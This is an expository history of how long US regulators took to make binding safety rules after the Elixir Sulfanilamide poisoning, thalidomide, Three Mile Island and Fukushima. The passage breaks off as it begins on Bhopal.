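# Time from disaster to binding regulation in past technology crises

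## How the time from disaster to rule is measured

Governments often write new safety rules for a technology only after it has killed people, and new rules for finance only after a crash. This delay has no single value. After the same disaster, an agency may seize a dangerous product within days, a legislature may pass a law within a year, and the last company may have a decade to obey it. Regulators can accurately be described as quick if the delay is measured to the seizure, or slow if it is measured to the last deadline, so a lag means little without its start and end dates.

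### Five dates and three lags

Five dates are enough to describe most American cases. Those cases are also the easiest to document, because federal agencies publish proposed and final rules in an official journal, the Federal Register, and Congress records its votes.

- The triggering event: the disaster, or the public disclosure of it.
- The first stopgap: a fast, temporary or case-specific measure that the government takes under powers it already holds, such as seizing a product.
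- The statute: the day the president signs a new law.
- The final rule: the day an agency publishes a rule that it can enforce.
- The last compliance date: the day by which the last regulated party must comply.

There are three lags, and each starts at the triggering event. The enactment lag ends when the president signs the statute, the rule lag ends when the agency publishes its final rule, and the compliance lag ends on the last compliance date. A stopgap measure usually comes well before any of these dates, and it may be the public's only protection in the meantime.

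Not every case has all five dates. An agency that already has the power to make a rule needs no new statute, and some statutes bind firms directly without any rule. The starting date can also be hard to set, because a drug may do harm for weeks before a doctor connects it with the deaths, whereas a plane crash is public within the hour. Many rules have a phase-in, a schedule that applies the rule to different firms or equipment on different dates. Some exempt existing products, temporarily or permanently, which lawyers call grandfathering. The compliance lag doesn't count permanently exempt products, so a rule can appear to be fully in force while old products remain on sale unchanged.

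### From statute to enforceable rule

A statute seldom contains all the details that an airline or a drug maker has to follow. Congress leaves an agency to write them, partly because agencies have the technical expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Sometimes the statute sets a date by which the agency must issue the rule, called a statutory deadline. A valid rule binds people and courts just as a statute does.

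The default procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register and cites its legal authority. The public can then submit comments, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review them and may change its proposal before publishing a final rule with its reasons and its replies to the comments.

The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs must also review a significant rule twice, before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version. If the rule would have large economic effects, the agency must show that the benefits justify the costs. President Reagan set up this review in 1981, so rules from the 1960s and 1970s did not go through it.

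The rule lag ends when the final rule is published, so it excludes any later delays or legal challenges. A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a "major" rule, one with a large effect on the economy. The agency can set compliance dates years after that. Congress can overturn the rule by joint resolution, and a firm that objects can sue. A court may strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority or skipped a required procedure, and the agency may then have to start again. Lawsuits can also speed up regulation, since a court can compel an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

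Agencies can act faster through tools such as the interim final rule, which binds firms before the agency has considered any public comments. The agency asks for comments afterwards and may then revise the rule. To take this route, it usually has to find "good cause", meaning that the ordinary procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies don't often do this for important rules. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, including 128 that agencies issued without a prior proposal. Of those 128, 116 were interim final rules, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116. Fifty-five of the 128 dealt with COVID-19. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued between two and ten major rules a year without a prior proposal.

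An order is narrower than either kind of rule because it binds only the firm or licensee it names. The Federal Trade Commission's cease-and-desist order against false advertising is an old example. Hoge's *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation* describes how Congress strengthened these orders in 1938. An order became final after a set time, and a firm that then violated it owed up to $5,000. The order did not bind a competitor with an equally false advertisement, so the Commission had to proceed against that competitor separately. A final rule covers every firm in the class it describes, including firms that enter the business later.

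### Policy windows and focusing events

Measuring the time from a disaster to a law assumes that the disaster contributed to the law. The standard account of how it might comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, summarized in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). Kingdon described problems, proposed solutions and political conditions as separate streams. Policy can change when advocates join the three during a short "policy window", and a disaster can open such a window by forcing a problem onto the agenda. Kingdon called such a disaster a focusing event. His definition was loose, and in 1997 Thomas Birkland narrowed it to events that are sudden, relatively rare and harmful, that affect a definable place or group, and that officials and the public learn about at virtually the same time. Most windows close before advocates use them. Cairney and Zahariadis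 (2016) explain that attention often moves on before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so it helps to have one already. On how long a window lasts, Birkland says in a 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, that he looked for effects in the two years after an event, but he allows that some fade much sooner and others last much longer.

Congress has particular reasons to need such a push. In *Legislating for the Future*, Gould and Van Loo point out that the costs of preventing a catastrophe fall in the present, often on a few large firms that can easily organize against a bill. The benefits come later, are spread across the public and are hard to trace. Their main case is financial crises, though they see similar difficulties with climate change, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. A crisis can overcome these obstacles for a time. But if that time lasts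 only a year or two, Congress may be able to pass a statute, and the obstacles may still return before the agency has written the rule.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

A poisoning in 1937 shows how the dates work in practice. Patients had safely taken sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections, as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history in the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), counts 633 shipments, the first in early September,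 and more than 100 deaths in 15 states. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

On October 11, doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, which warned the public as soon as its laboratory had found the poison. October 11 is therefore a reasonable date for the triggering event, although one could argue for the first shipments, about five weeks earlier. The FDA learned of the deaths on October 14 and sent inspectors out at once. It put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. This stopgap was very fast, but its legal basis was weak. The FDA could not act against a drug just because it was poisonous, so it made 25 seizures on a charge of misbranding, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. Ballentine writes that if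 Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery.

Congress was already considering a bill to replace the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Senator Royal Copeland of New York had introduced the first version on June 12, 1933, and by the fall of 1937 the fifth principal version had passed the Senate and was waiting in a House committee. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the first version, concluded in his history *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that none of the versions would necessarily have prevented the poisonings. They would have given the FDA a sound reason to seize the drug, but they did not require a manufacturer to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Copeland introduced a separate bill to require this during a brief session at the end of 1937. The House added a similar text to the general bill,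 which it passed on June 1, 1938. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, making the enactment lag 257 days.

The new-drug section took effect the same day and bound firms without an agency rule. A manufacturer had to file an application with evidence of safety, and the government could refuse it by order. U.S. Congress (1938) excluded older drugs from the definition of "new drug" if they had been subject to the 1906 law and their labels still made the same claims about their use.

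Most other parts of the Act were to take effect after twelve months, according to the effective-date clause reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 301* (1995). The government published its first regulations on December 28, 1938. Whether they end the rule lag is debatable. Hoge, a lawyer for the makers of proprietary medicines, called them interpretative and noted that hearings on the regulations with the force of law had not begun. On June 23, 1939, two days before the main effective date, U.S. Congress (1939) postponed several provisions, mostly on labeling, until January 1, 1940. It also directed the Secretary of Agriculture to extend the deadline to July 1, 1940 for certain labels and containers printed before February 1939, where firms would otherwise lose valuable stocks. Labels for drugs under the new-drug section got no such extension.

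| End date | From the reported deaths (October 11, 1937) | From the first reform bill (June 12, 1933) |
|---|---|---|
| FDA begins its response, October 14, 1937 | 3 days | 4 years 4 months |
| Statute signed and new-drug section in force, June 25, 1938 | 8½ months | 5 years |
| First regulations, December 28, 1938 | 14½ months | 5½ years |
| Most of the Act in force, June 25, 1939 | 20½ months | 6 years |
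| Postponed provisions in force, January 1, 1940 | 2 years 3 months | 6 years 7 months |
| Last extension for old labels ends, July 1, 1940 | 2 years 9 months | 7 years |

Moving the start to 1933 lengthens the enactment lag from eight and a half months to five years. The longer figure measures how long Congress took to fix a law that its critics already considered inadequate. The start could be even earlier, since Cavers records that previous administrations had ignored the FDA's own criticisms of the 1906 Act. But five years is wrong for the new-drug section, because the 1933 bill did not contain it and Copeland proposed it only after the deaths. The shorter figure leaves out four years of drafting and bargaining, without which the House would have had no general bill ready for the new section.

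It is also unclear how much the deaths sped up the rest of the Act. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, credits public outcry with propelling the bill through Congress. Cavers, writing within months of the signing, directly credits the disaster only with the new-drug section. He saw little reason at any point to doubt that some law would pass, and he complained that the general public knew almost nothing about it. Opposition to the bill continued after the poisonings. Apple growers, who feared tighter limits on lead and arsenic residues from their sprays, won a clause in the House that would have let any one of more than 80 federal district courts block a regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture said keeping the 1906 law would be better than passing the bill with that clause. House and Senate negotiators softened the clause two weeks before Roosevelt signed.

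## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

President Kennedy signed the 1962 Drug Amendments 87 days after a newspaper story turned the sedative thalidomide into a national scandal. The 1938 Act had taken 257 days from the first reported deaths. The 1962 response was fast for new drugs but slow for drugs already in pharmacies. In 2022, the FDA was still ruling on whether some of those older drugs worked.

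### The enactment lag and its starting dates

Chemie Grünenthal, a German company, released thalidomide in the late 1950s, and doctors soon found that it relieved morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961. Grünenthal then withdrew it in Germany, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Many of the affected children had shortened or missing arms and legs. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of birth defects worldwide at more than 10,000.

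The FDA never approved thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the agency, recommended against it. About 20,000 American patients received the drug anyway, because the 1938 Act had left clinical trials almost uncontrolled. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, explains that a company could freely distribute an unapproved drug to qualified investigators as long as it labeled the drug as investigational. The FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects linked to thalidomide in the United States, according to its own history, *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

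On July 15, 1962, the Washington Post ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz about Kelsey's role. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been trying for years to tighten the drug laws, but had made no progress, which the news site Capital & Main blames on industry lobbying. His subcommittee had opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. The hearings were initially about prices, according to FDA historian John Swann in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Kefauver introduced his bill, S. 1552, in April 1961.

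Some reference works wrongly date the bill to July 19, 1962, which would make Congress look faster than it was. That date cannot be right, because the Senate numbers its bills in order and had reached S. 3668 by August 23 (Congressional Record, 1962). No senator voted against the bill on August 23, and the House approved the final text 347 to 0 on October 4, according to *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226* in Voteview's database of roll calls. The same reference works give the votes as 78 to 22 in the Senate and 347 to 88 in the House. The 22 senators were absent, and party leaders announced that all of them would have voted yes. The 88 in the House were probably members who did not vote.

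Kennedy signed the bill on October 10, 1962, 87 days after the Post story, about 11 months after the German withdrawal and nearly three years after the first hearing. The hearings are a poor starting point for the enactment lag because they began as an inquiry into prices, two years before thalidomide left the German market. The withdrawal is a more accurate starting point than the story for measuring how long American patients waited for better protection after the harm came to light, because the danger was public knowledge in Germany eight months before the story ran. This choice is closer, though, since most Americans first heard of the harm in July 1962, which makes the story a better fit for Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

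The government took stopgap measures before Congress acted. The FDA launched a nationwide program to recover the remaining thalidomide, and Kennedy warned at a press conference that people might have it in their medicine cabinets. By August 9, 25 days after the story, the administration had also used its existing powers to propose new rules for drug trials.

### How Congress strengthened a weakened bill

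Kefauver's original bill aimed to tighten control of drug makers and lower prices, but it lacked support in the Senate. By the summer of 1962, little of it was left. *Watering the Drug Bill* (The Nation, August 11, 1962) predicted that the version reaching the Senate floor would retain little of what Kefauver had wanted.

The FDA then drafted provisions for the bill aimed at preventing another thalidomide disaster. On August 23 the Senate added authority to require animal tests before human trials, but it rejected Kefauver's attempt to lower drug prices, as the New York Times reported in *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*. The House passed its own version on September 27, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a common text within a few days.

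Contemporaries had little doubt that thalidomide had caused this turn. Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois, an admirer of Kefauver, told the Senate right after the vote that thalidomide had vindicated Kefauver, and that men who had fought him were now pretending to have supported him all along. Time's *Medicine* (1962), written the week after the signing, accused Kefauver of wanting to put the industry in a straitjacket, but it also concluded that shock over thalidomide, rather than his three-year investigation, had got the law passed.

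Still, much of what Congress passed came from the investigation. The most important new requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was a very effective sedative. The requirement owed more to the hearings, where pharmacologists had described how poor the evidence for many drugs was. Temple, an FDA official, later said in a history published by the FDA that thalidomide had put the drug law "in play" and so given Congress the chance to make major changes. As in 1938, the law passed soon after the disaster partly because Congress had already done years of work.

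### New drugs and drug trials

Under the 1938 Act, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected. The 1962 amendments required the FDA to approve each new drug before sale. The agency had 180 days to approve the drug or offer the manufacturer a hearing, unless both sides agreed to more time.

The manufacturer also had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts. The results had to be good enough for such experts to conclude fairly that the drug would do what its label claimed, so a doctor's testimonial was no longer enough. For new drugs, these requirements applied from the day of signing, without any further rule, so the lag from the Post story to a binding requirement was also 87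 days.

Congress also gave the government a faster way to remove a dangerous drug. Withdrawing an approval normally required notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but if there was an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare could suspend the approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards. The Secretary could not delegate that decision, even to the FDA. Time's article overstated the new power when it reported that the FDA could summarily withdraw any drug that proved unsafe or ineffective.

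Companies could ship an unapproved drug to investigators for clinical trials only under an exemption from the approval requirement, and the amendments let the government attach conditions to that exemption. For example, it could require a company to submit animal test results first or obtain each investigator's signed promise to supervise the patients. The government could choose whether to impose these conditions, but the amendments made consent mandatory. Investigators had to certify that they would tell people the drug was experimental and obtain their consent. A broad exception let investigators skip this step where it was not feasible or, in their professional judgment, not in the patient's best interests.

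The trial rules proposed in August 1962 already covered some of this, though even the head of the FDA was unsure what they said. Commissioner George Larrick told a Senate subcommittee on August 9 that he believed a company would have to wait ten days between submitting its animal tests and starting on humans. A week later he corrected himself in a letter to the chairman, Hubert Humphrey. The proposal had no waiting period, so a company could begin as soon as it had notified the FDA, which could then review the material and stop the trial. Humphrey warned that the agency's silence would amount to consent, and that its files were in such disorder that the rules could become "a farce". The FDA published the final rules in January 1963, making the rule lag about six months from the Post story. That is quick for a rule of this importance, but the FDA had a head start, having proposed the rules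 two months before the president signed the law.

The provisions on manufacturing standards, antibiotic testing and the reporting of experience with approved drugs took effect later, on May 1, 1963.

### Drugs already on sale

The FDA had approved thousands of drugs between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. Congress gave their manufacturers two years from the signing, until October 10, 1964, before the agency could withdraw one of these approvals for lack of evidence that the drug worked. This grace period covered only the uses already on the label. A company that wanted to add a new use had to show the drug was effective for it.

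Another group of drugs got a permanent exemption from the effectiveness requirement, provided their labels kept recommending the same uses. These drugs had been on sale the day before the signing, did not legally count as "new drugs" and had no application in effect under the 1938 Act. One company, USV, sold products containing a compound from citrus fruit. After the FDA moved to withdraw approvals for all drugs of that kind, USV asked the courts to declare its products exempt. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1973.

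Once the grace period ended, the FDA could act on the old drugs, but it had no evaluation of them and did not begin one until 1966, when it hired the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council to review them. That July, the FDA asked manufacturers for evidence in a Federal Register notice. Thirty panels of experts examined some 16,000 claimed uses, and the council delivered its final report, *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), almost five years after the grace period had ended. According to *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, only 12 percent of the drugs were effective for every use their makers claimed.

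The panels could only advise, so in 1968 the FDA set up the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI) program to turn their findings into binding decisions. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* describes the procedure. The agency reviewed each report and published its initial findings. If it classified a drug as effective for at least one use, the manufacturer needed an approved supplement to its original application. If the evidence was inadequate, the manufacturer could request a hearing, and the agency had to deal with that request before it could withdraw the approval.

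The findings also applied to copies of the reviewed drugs and to closely related drugs, many of which companies had put on sale without approval. The FDA estimated that there were five such products for every approved one, which implies about 17,000 in addition to the roughly 3,400 approved products under review.

The American Public Health Association sued over the slow progress. In August 1972, nearly ten years after the signing, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the government in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), and then put the FDA on a schedule for completing the work. The lawsuit sped up enforcement, but the program was still unfinished twelve years later.

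In a frequently repeated count for 1984, 2,225 products were effective, 1,051 were not and 167 were pending. The FDA had therefore completed final action on 3,276 products, about a third of which failed. The figure often given for final actions is 3,443, but that must be the total under review, since it includes the pending products. In 2016 the FDA told Congress that about 2,225 of approximately 3,400 products had proved effective by 1984, which is consistent with this count. "Effective" here means effective for at least one use, which is why the share is so much higher than the panels' 12 percent.

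### What remained after 1984

The last cases have taken longer than all the others together. In August 2006, the FDA listed 17 pending items. By March 2016, it had closed seven of them and added two, leaving 12, according to an agency update published in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016). These 12 covered about 20 active ingredients and just under 250 listed products, only about 50 of which were associated with an FDA approval. The agency issued more final decisions in 2020 and 2022, the latest on April 25, 2022, about pills that combine a sedative with an antispasmodic drug.

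| End date | From the German withdrawal (November 1961) | From the Post story (July 15, 1962) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute signed, new drugs need proof of effectiveness, October 10, 1962 | 11 months | 87 days |
| Final rules on drug trials, January 1963 | 14 months | 6 months |
| Grace period for older drugs ends, October 10, 1964 | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 3 months |
| Court rules against the government, August 23, 1972 | 10 years 9 months | 10 years 1 month |
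| Latest final decision on an older drug, April 25, 2022 | 60 years 5 months | 59 years 9 months |

The compliance lag continues past the last row, because the FDA still lists six open proceedings. Its policy is to let companies keep selling the drugs in question until it decides, so a manufacturer with weak evidence has good reason to request a hearing and little reason to hurry it. One of the six concerns Donnatal, which contains a barbiturate. Its docket dates from 1975, and the manufacturer's request for a hearing was still open in 2016.

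## Three Mile Island and the reactor action plan

After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could impose binding safety changes without new legislation. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it licensed every commercial reactor in the country and could change the terms of a license or shut a plant by order, so there is no enactment lag to measure. The NRC ordered a first set of safety changes about nine months after the accident, but nearly five years after it, the agency was still turning utilities' promises on later changes into binding orders.

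### Bulletins, a task force and the first orders

The accident began when the plant's Unit 2 reactor lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control room lights did not reliably show operators whether it was open. Part of the reactor core melted.

Four days later the NRC sent its first bulletin to other plants. NRC's *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979) described the accident and requested certain actions, aimed mainly at reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The bulletin was only a request, but in May the NRC ordered the other operating Babcock & Wilcox plants to stay shut until their owners had made some initial changes. TMIA's *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by a local campaign group, records that on July 2, three months after the accident, the NRC ordered the undamaged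 Unit 1 at Three Mile Island to stay shut indefinitely. Hearings followed on whether Unit 1 could run safely, and the interim shutdown lasted more than six years, until Unit 1 restarted in October 1985.

In May 1979, the NRC formed a task force of engineers and scientists to make recommendations for the rest of the industry. The task force published its short-term recommendations in July, according to the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report*. The July report is usually called NUREG-0578. "NUREG" labels a series of NRC staff reports, and publication in the series does not make a recommendation binding.

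NUREG-0578 proposed 20 licensing requirements and three new general rules. The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, supported almost all of it but thought the schedule should be more flexible and perhaps longer. On September 13 the NRC sent the requirements, with a few additions, to all operating licensees and gave them 30 days to commit to a schedule. Some changes were due by January 1, 1980, and others a year later. In the same letter, the NRC put off work on two of the three general rules, both about hydrogen in reactor buildings.

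By December the utilities and the NRC staff had agreed on 98 percent of the changes and 90 percent of the dates. The NRC then turned these promises into legal obligations. *Licensing Actions Relative to Implementation of Lessons Learned Short Term Requirements* (Eisenhut, 1979), a memo from the acting head of the division for operating reactors, sorted the plants by what their owners had promised. Plants whose owners had committed in writing to finish by January 1 got only a letter. Those whose owners had committed to the end of January got a "confirmatory order", which made the commitment enforceable. Owners that accepted the changes but not the dates got an order to "show cause", which required them to comply or explain why they should not.

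Both types of order required the owner to make the changes by the deadline or keep the reactor shut. Anyone affected could request a hearing within 20 days, but the request did not suspend the order. An owner who could prove that a part was unavailable had 30 days from its delivery to install it. No plant could run after June 1, 1980 with any of the changes missing.

Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, announced the orders on January 2, 1980, 280 days after the accident. According to the transcript of his press briefing, NRC's *Lessons Learned From Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), 30 of the 68 plants that received a letter or an order had met the January 1 deadline, some by shutting down until they had made the changes. Another 14 would comply by the end of the month. Nineteen were waiting for equipment, and the remaining five were in regions where the Department of Energy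 was worried about the electricity supply. The advisers had been right to doubt the schedule, since fewer than half of the plants met it.

Reporters asked Denton why he had not shut down the late plants. He answered that about half of them had outages planned before the end of June, several only days away. He estimated that a typical plant needed eight to ten days to make the changes and that replacement power cost about $250,000 a day, so an unplanned shutdown would have cost about $2 million to $2.5 million. Denton said that the price of power had not influenced his decisions. Still, the extra month spared many owners that expense, and he knew of only three plants that had to shut down solely because of the new requirements.

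One reporter suspected that utilities without the equipment were stalling, since they had known of the requirements since September. Denton had considered that too, and his staff had called the manufacturers and found that the main supplier had sold all its stock and was making more. Older plants also had more work to do than the newest ones, which already had good controls for sealing off the reactor building. The work included rewiring these controls so that valves would not reopen automatically, for which one utility needed 11,000 feet of wire.

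The January orders were quick partly because they were narrow. They required, for example, a direct indicator of whether a relief valve was open, and an engineer on every shift to advise the operators. Denton was confident the changes would prevent another accident like Three Mile Island, but he did not claim they would prevent other kinds. Preventing those would require what he called "far more sweeping changes" in how companies designed and ran their plants.

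### The Action Plan and how it became binding

President Carter appointed a 12-member commission two weeks after the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. It reported in October 1979, and Carter published his response on December 7. The NRC's later review of its own progress, *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989), lists proposals ranging from operator training to supplies of potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The NRC could act on most of them under its existing powers. One proposal, to replace the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator, required a statute, which Congress never passed.

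The NRC combined the commission's recommendations with those of several other inquiries in its Three Mile Island Action Plan, NUREG-0660, published in May 1980. GAO's *Do NRC Plans Adequately Address Regulatory Deficiencies* (1980) counted 51 major tasks in a draft, and GAO later counted 176 separate items in the plan. Some items were for the NRC's staff, including research and the drafting of new rules. Others were for utilities, but the plan did not bind any utility to carry them out.

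In September 1980 the NRC sent utilities a draft of the requirements that the commissioners had approved so far, held four regional meetings to hear objections, and revised the text. It issued the result on October 31 as NUREG-0737, with a covering letter, NRC's *Post TMI Requirements, NUREG-0737 (Generic Letter 80-90)* (1980). The eight-week process somewhat resembled notice-and-comment rulemaking, but it did not produce a rule. The NRC called the items "requirements" and said that it expected utilities to meet them, but the letter's immediate legal force came from a regulation that lets the NRC demand information from a licensee. Each utility had 45 days to confirm the dates for meeting the requirements, or to propose later ones with reasons and explain how it would keep the plant safe in the meantime. The NRC would then issue orders where necessary to make the commitments enforceable.

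Companies still applying for an operating license had less room to bargain. If an item was due before the expected license date, the company had to complete it before receiving the license.

For existing plants, the NRC could take years to turn utilities' commitments into orders. One order for an operating plant was based on six letters the utility sent between December 1980 and March 1981, according to the NRC record. The NRC collected commitments on the later items in another round of letters in 1982. On March 14, 1983, it sent Carolina Power & Light orders for the two reactors at its Brunswick plant, covering items originally due on or after July 1, 1981 (NRC, 1983). NRC's *Order Confirming Licensee Commitments on Post-TMI Related Issues* did the same for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. Brunswick's owner may have finished some of this work long before March 1983, since a utility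 could keep its promises without an order. But until the orders were issued, the NRC would have had a weaker case for penalizing the company if it had not done the work.

### The emergency planning rule

Emergency planning was the main subject on which the NRC quickly made a general rule. Few plants had tested plans for protecting nearby residents. In September 1979 the agency expected to finish a rule by January 1980. It published a proposal in December 1979 and the final rule on August 19, 1980, seven months late and nearly 17 months after the accident. That was still a short time for a rule with full notice and comment.

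The rule made a license depend on adequate emergency plans inside the plant and in the surrounding communities. The NRC had no authority over state and county officials, so it required utilities to obtain their cooperation. Utilities also had to be able to warn the public promptly, in practice usually with sirens, by July 1, 1981. Many missed that deadline, and the NRC moved it to February 1, 1982. The compliance lag for this part of the rule was therefore at least two years and ten months.

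| Step | Date | Time from the accident | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bulletin | April 1, 1979 | 4 days | Requested action |
| Order keeping Unit 1 shut | July 2, 1979 | 3 months | Bound one plant |
| Short-term report, NUREG-0578 | July 1979 | 4 months | None by itself |
| Orders on the short-term changes | January 2, 1980 | 9 months | Bound each plant named |
| Action Plan, NUREG-0660 | May 1980 | 14 months | None by itself |
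| Emergency planning rule | August 19, 1980 | nearly 17 months | Bound all operating plants and applicants |
| Letter with NUREG-0737 | October 31, 1980 | 19 months | Required a reply |
| Orders on later items at Brunswick | March 14, 1983 | nearly 4 years | Bound one plant |

### The 1985 audit

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, published an audit of the Action Plan in July 1985, five years after the plan. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* covered both the NRC's own work and the utilities' progress. GAO recommended only that the NRC give Congress a single report on the status of each of the 176 items. The NRC delivered that report on January 23, 1987, nearly eight years after the accident.

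### Control rooms and fitness for duty

The review of control rooms is an example of a slow item, even though nobody disputed that control rooms had contributed to the accident. The NRC wanted each utility to examine its control room for displays and switches that could mislead operators. In October 1980 it told utilities that it would require these reviews "in the coming months". It also advised them to consider the layout at once, because many of the other required changes added new displays to the same panels. A utility that met the deadlines for those changes before its review might have to rearrange its panels again afterward.

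The detailed requirements took more than two years to appear. Eisenhut's *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements. Requirements for emergency response capability*, a supplement to NUREG-0737 dated January 1983, gave further instructions for the reviews and for a new display of the plant's most important safety readings. Each utility then had to negotiate its own schedule. The NRC record shows that one utility wrote to the agency four times between April 1983 and February 1984 before it received an order confirming its commitments. That order came at least four years and ten months after the accident, and it set dates for work still to be done. In a March 1989 review of its own program, the NRC reported that utilities had examined their control rooms and modified them as necessary, but its summary gave no completion dates for individual plants.

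A general rule could take even longer. The Action Plan called for a fitness-for-duty rule by 1982 to keep workers impaired by alcohol or drugs away from sensitive jobs. The NRC proposed one that year, but in 1986 it decided to rely on a voluntary industry program instead. It later returned to rulemaking and published the final rule in June 1989. This was more than ten years after the accident, even though the rule required no new reactor equipment and the NRC had the authority to issue it from the start.

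### The backfit rule

By the mid-1980s the NRC had also made it harder for itself to demand changes at existing plants. A backfit is a change that a new requirement or a new staff position forces on a licensed plant. The agency had adopted a backfit rule in 1970 but seldom applied it formally, and utilities complained that it had issued a great many requirements after Three Mile Island with little regard for cost or priority.

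A new rule in September 1985 required NRC staff to analyze most backfits before imposing them. The staff had to show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justified the cost. The NRC also had to justify the burden of many of its demands for information, which it had used to collect commitments under NUREG-0737.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued. In August 1987 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because it appeared to let the NRC consider cost even when deciding the minimum protection the public must have. The NRC reissued the rule in June 1988 with clearer exceptions that let the agency ignore cost if a change was necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or if the plant was violating an existing requirement. The court upheld this version in 1989.

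Under the revised rule, the NRC could probably still have issued the orders of January 1980, because it had described those changes as necessary for public health and safety. It might have had more trouble justifying the control-room reviews, because the benefit of making operator mistakes less likely is difficult to express in dollars. Supporters of the rule can argue that the Action Plan had given utilities and the NRC more than they could finish on time, so a test that removed the least valuable items might have sped up the rest. But this would have helped safety only if the test had kept valuable items whose benefits were hard to measure.

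The US responded to the Fukushima disaster in Japan under the revised rule. An earthquake and tsunami disabled the plant's cooling systems on March 11, 2011, and an NRC task force reported that July. On March 12, 2012, a year and a day after the disaster, the NRC ordered all operating plants to prepare for a long loss of power and to install better instruments in the pools that hold used fuel. It also ordered improved vents at 31 reactors with designs similar to Fukushima's. The commissioners justified the orders on emergency power and vents as necessary for adequate protection, so neither had to pass the cost test. They exempted the order on instruments from the rule. Plants originally had to comply with all three orders by the end of 2016, but the NRC later replaced the order on vents and allowed more time.

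A proposal to add filters to the vents, which would trap radioactive material during a severe accident, was handled differently. The staff calculated that the benefits did not cover the cost, but still recommended filters in 2012 after considering benefits it could not put a price on. The commissioners sent the question to a rulemaking in 2013 and ended it in 2015. The general rule on accidents beyond a plant's design appeared in August 2019, eight years and five months after Fukushima, and mostly codified what the 2012 orders already required.

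## Bhopal and US chemical process safety rules

After Three Mile Island, the NRC could order changes at every commercial reactor because it had licensed them all. No federal agency had such power over chemical plants, which is partly why a far deadlier disaster took longer to produce binding US safety rules. On the night of December 2–3, 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. More than 2,000 people died, according to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the standard that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) eventually issued. Later estimates are several times higher.

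Within two years of the Bhopal leak, Congress passed a law that made American plants disclose the hazardous chemicals they held. Detailed requirements for preventing accidents took much longer. OSHA published its standard in February 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not require plants to comply with its own rule until June 1999, fourteen and a half years after the leak.

### The right-to-know law of 1986

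Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. On August 11, 1985, eight months after Bhopal, the Institute plant released a different pesticide ingredient, aldicarb oxime, and injured 135 people. Nobody died, but the leak made it harder to treat Bhopal as a problem limited to poorer countries.

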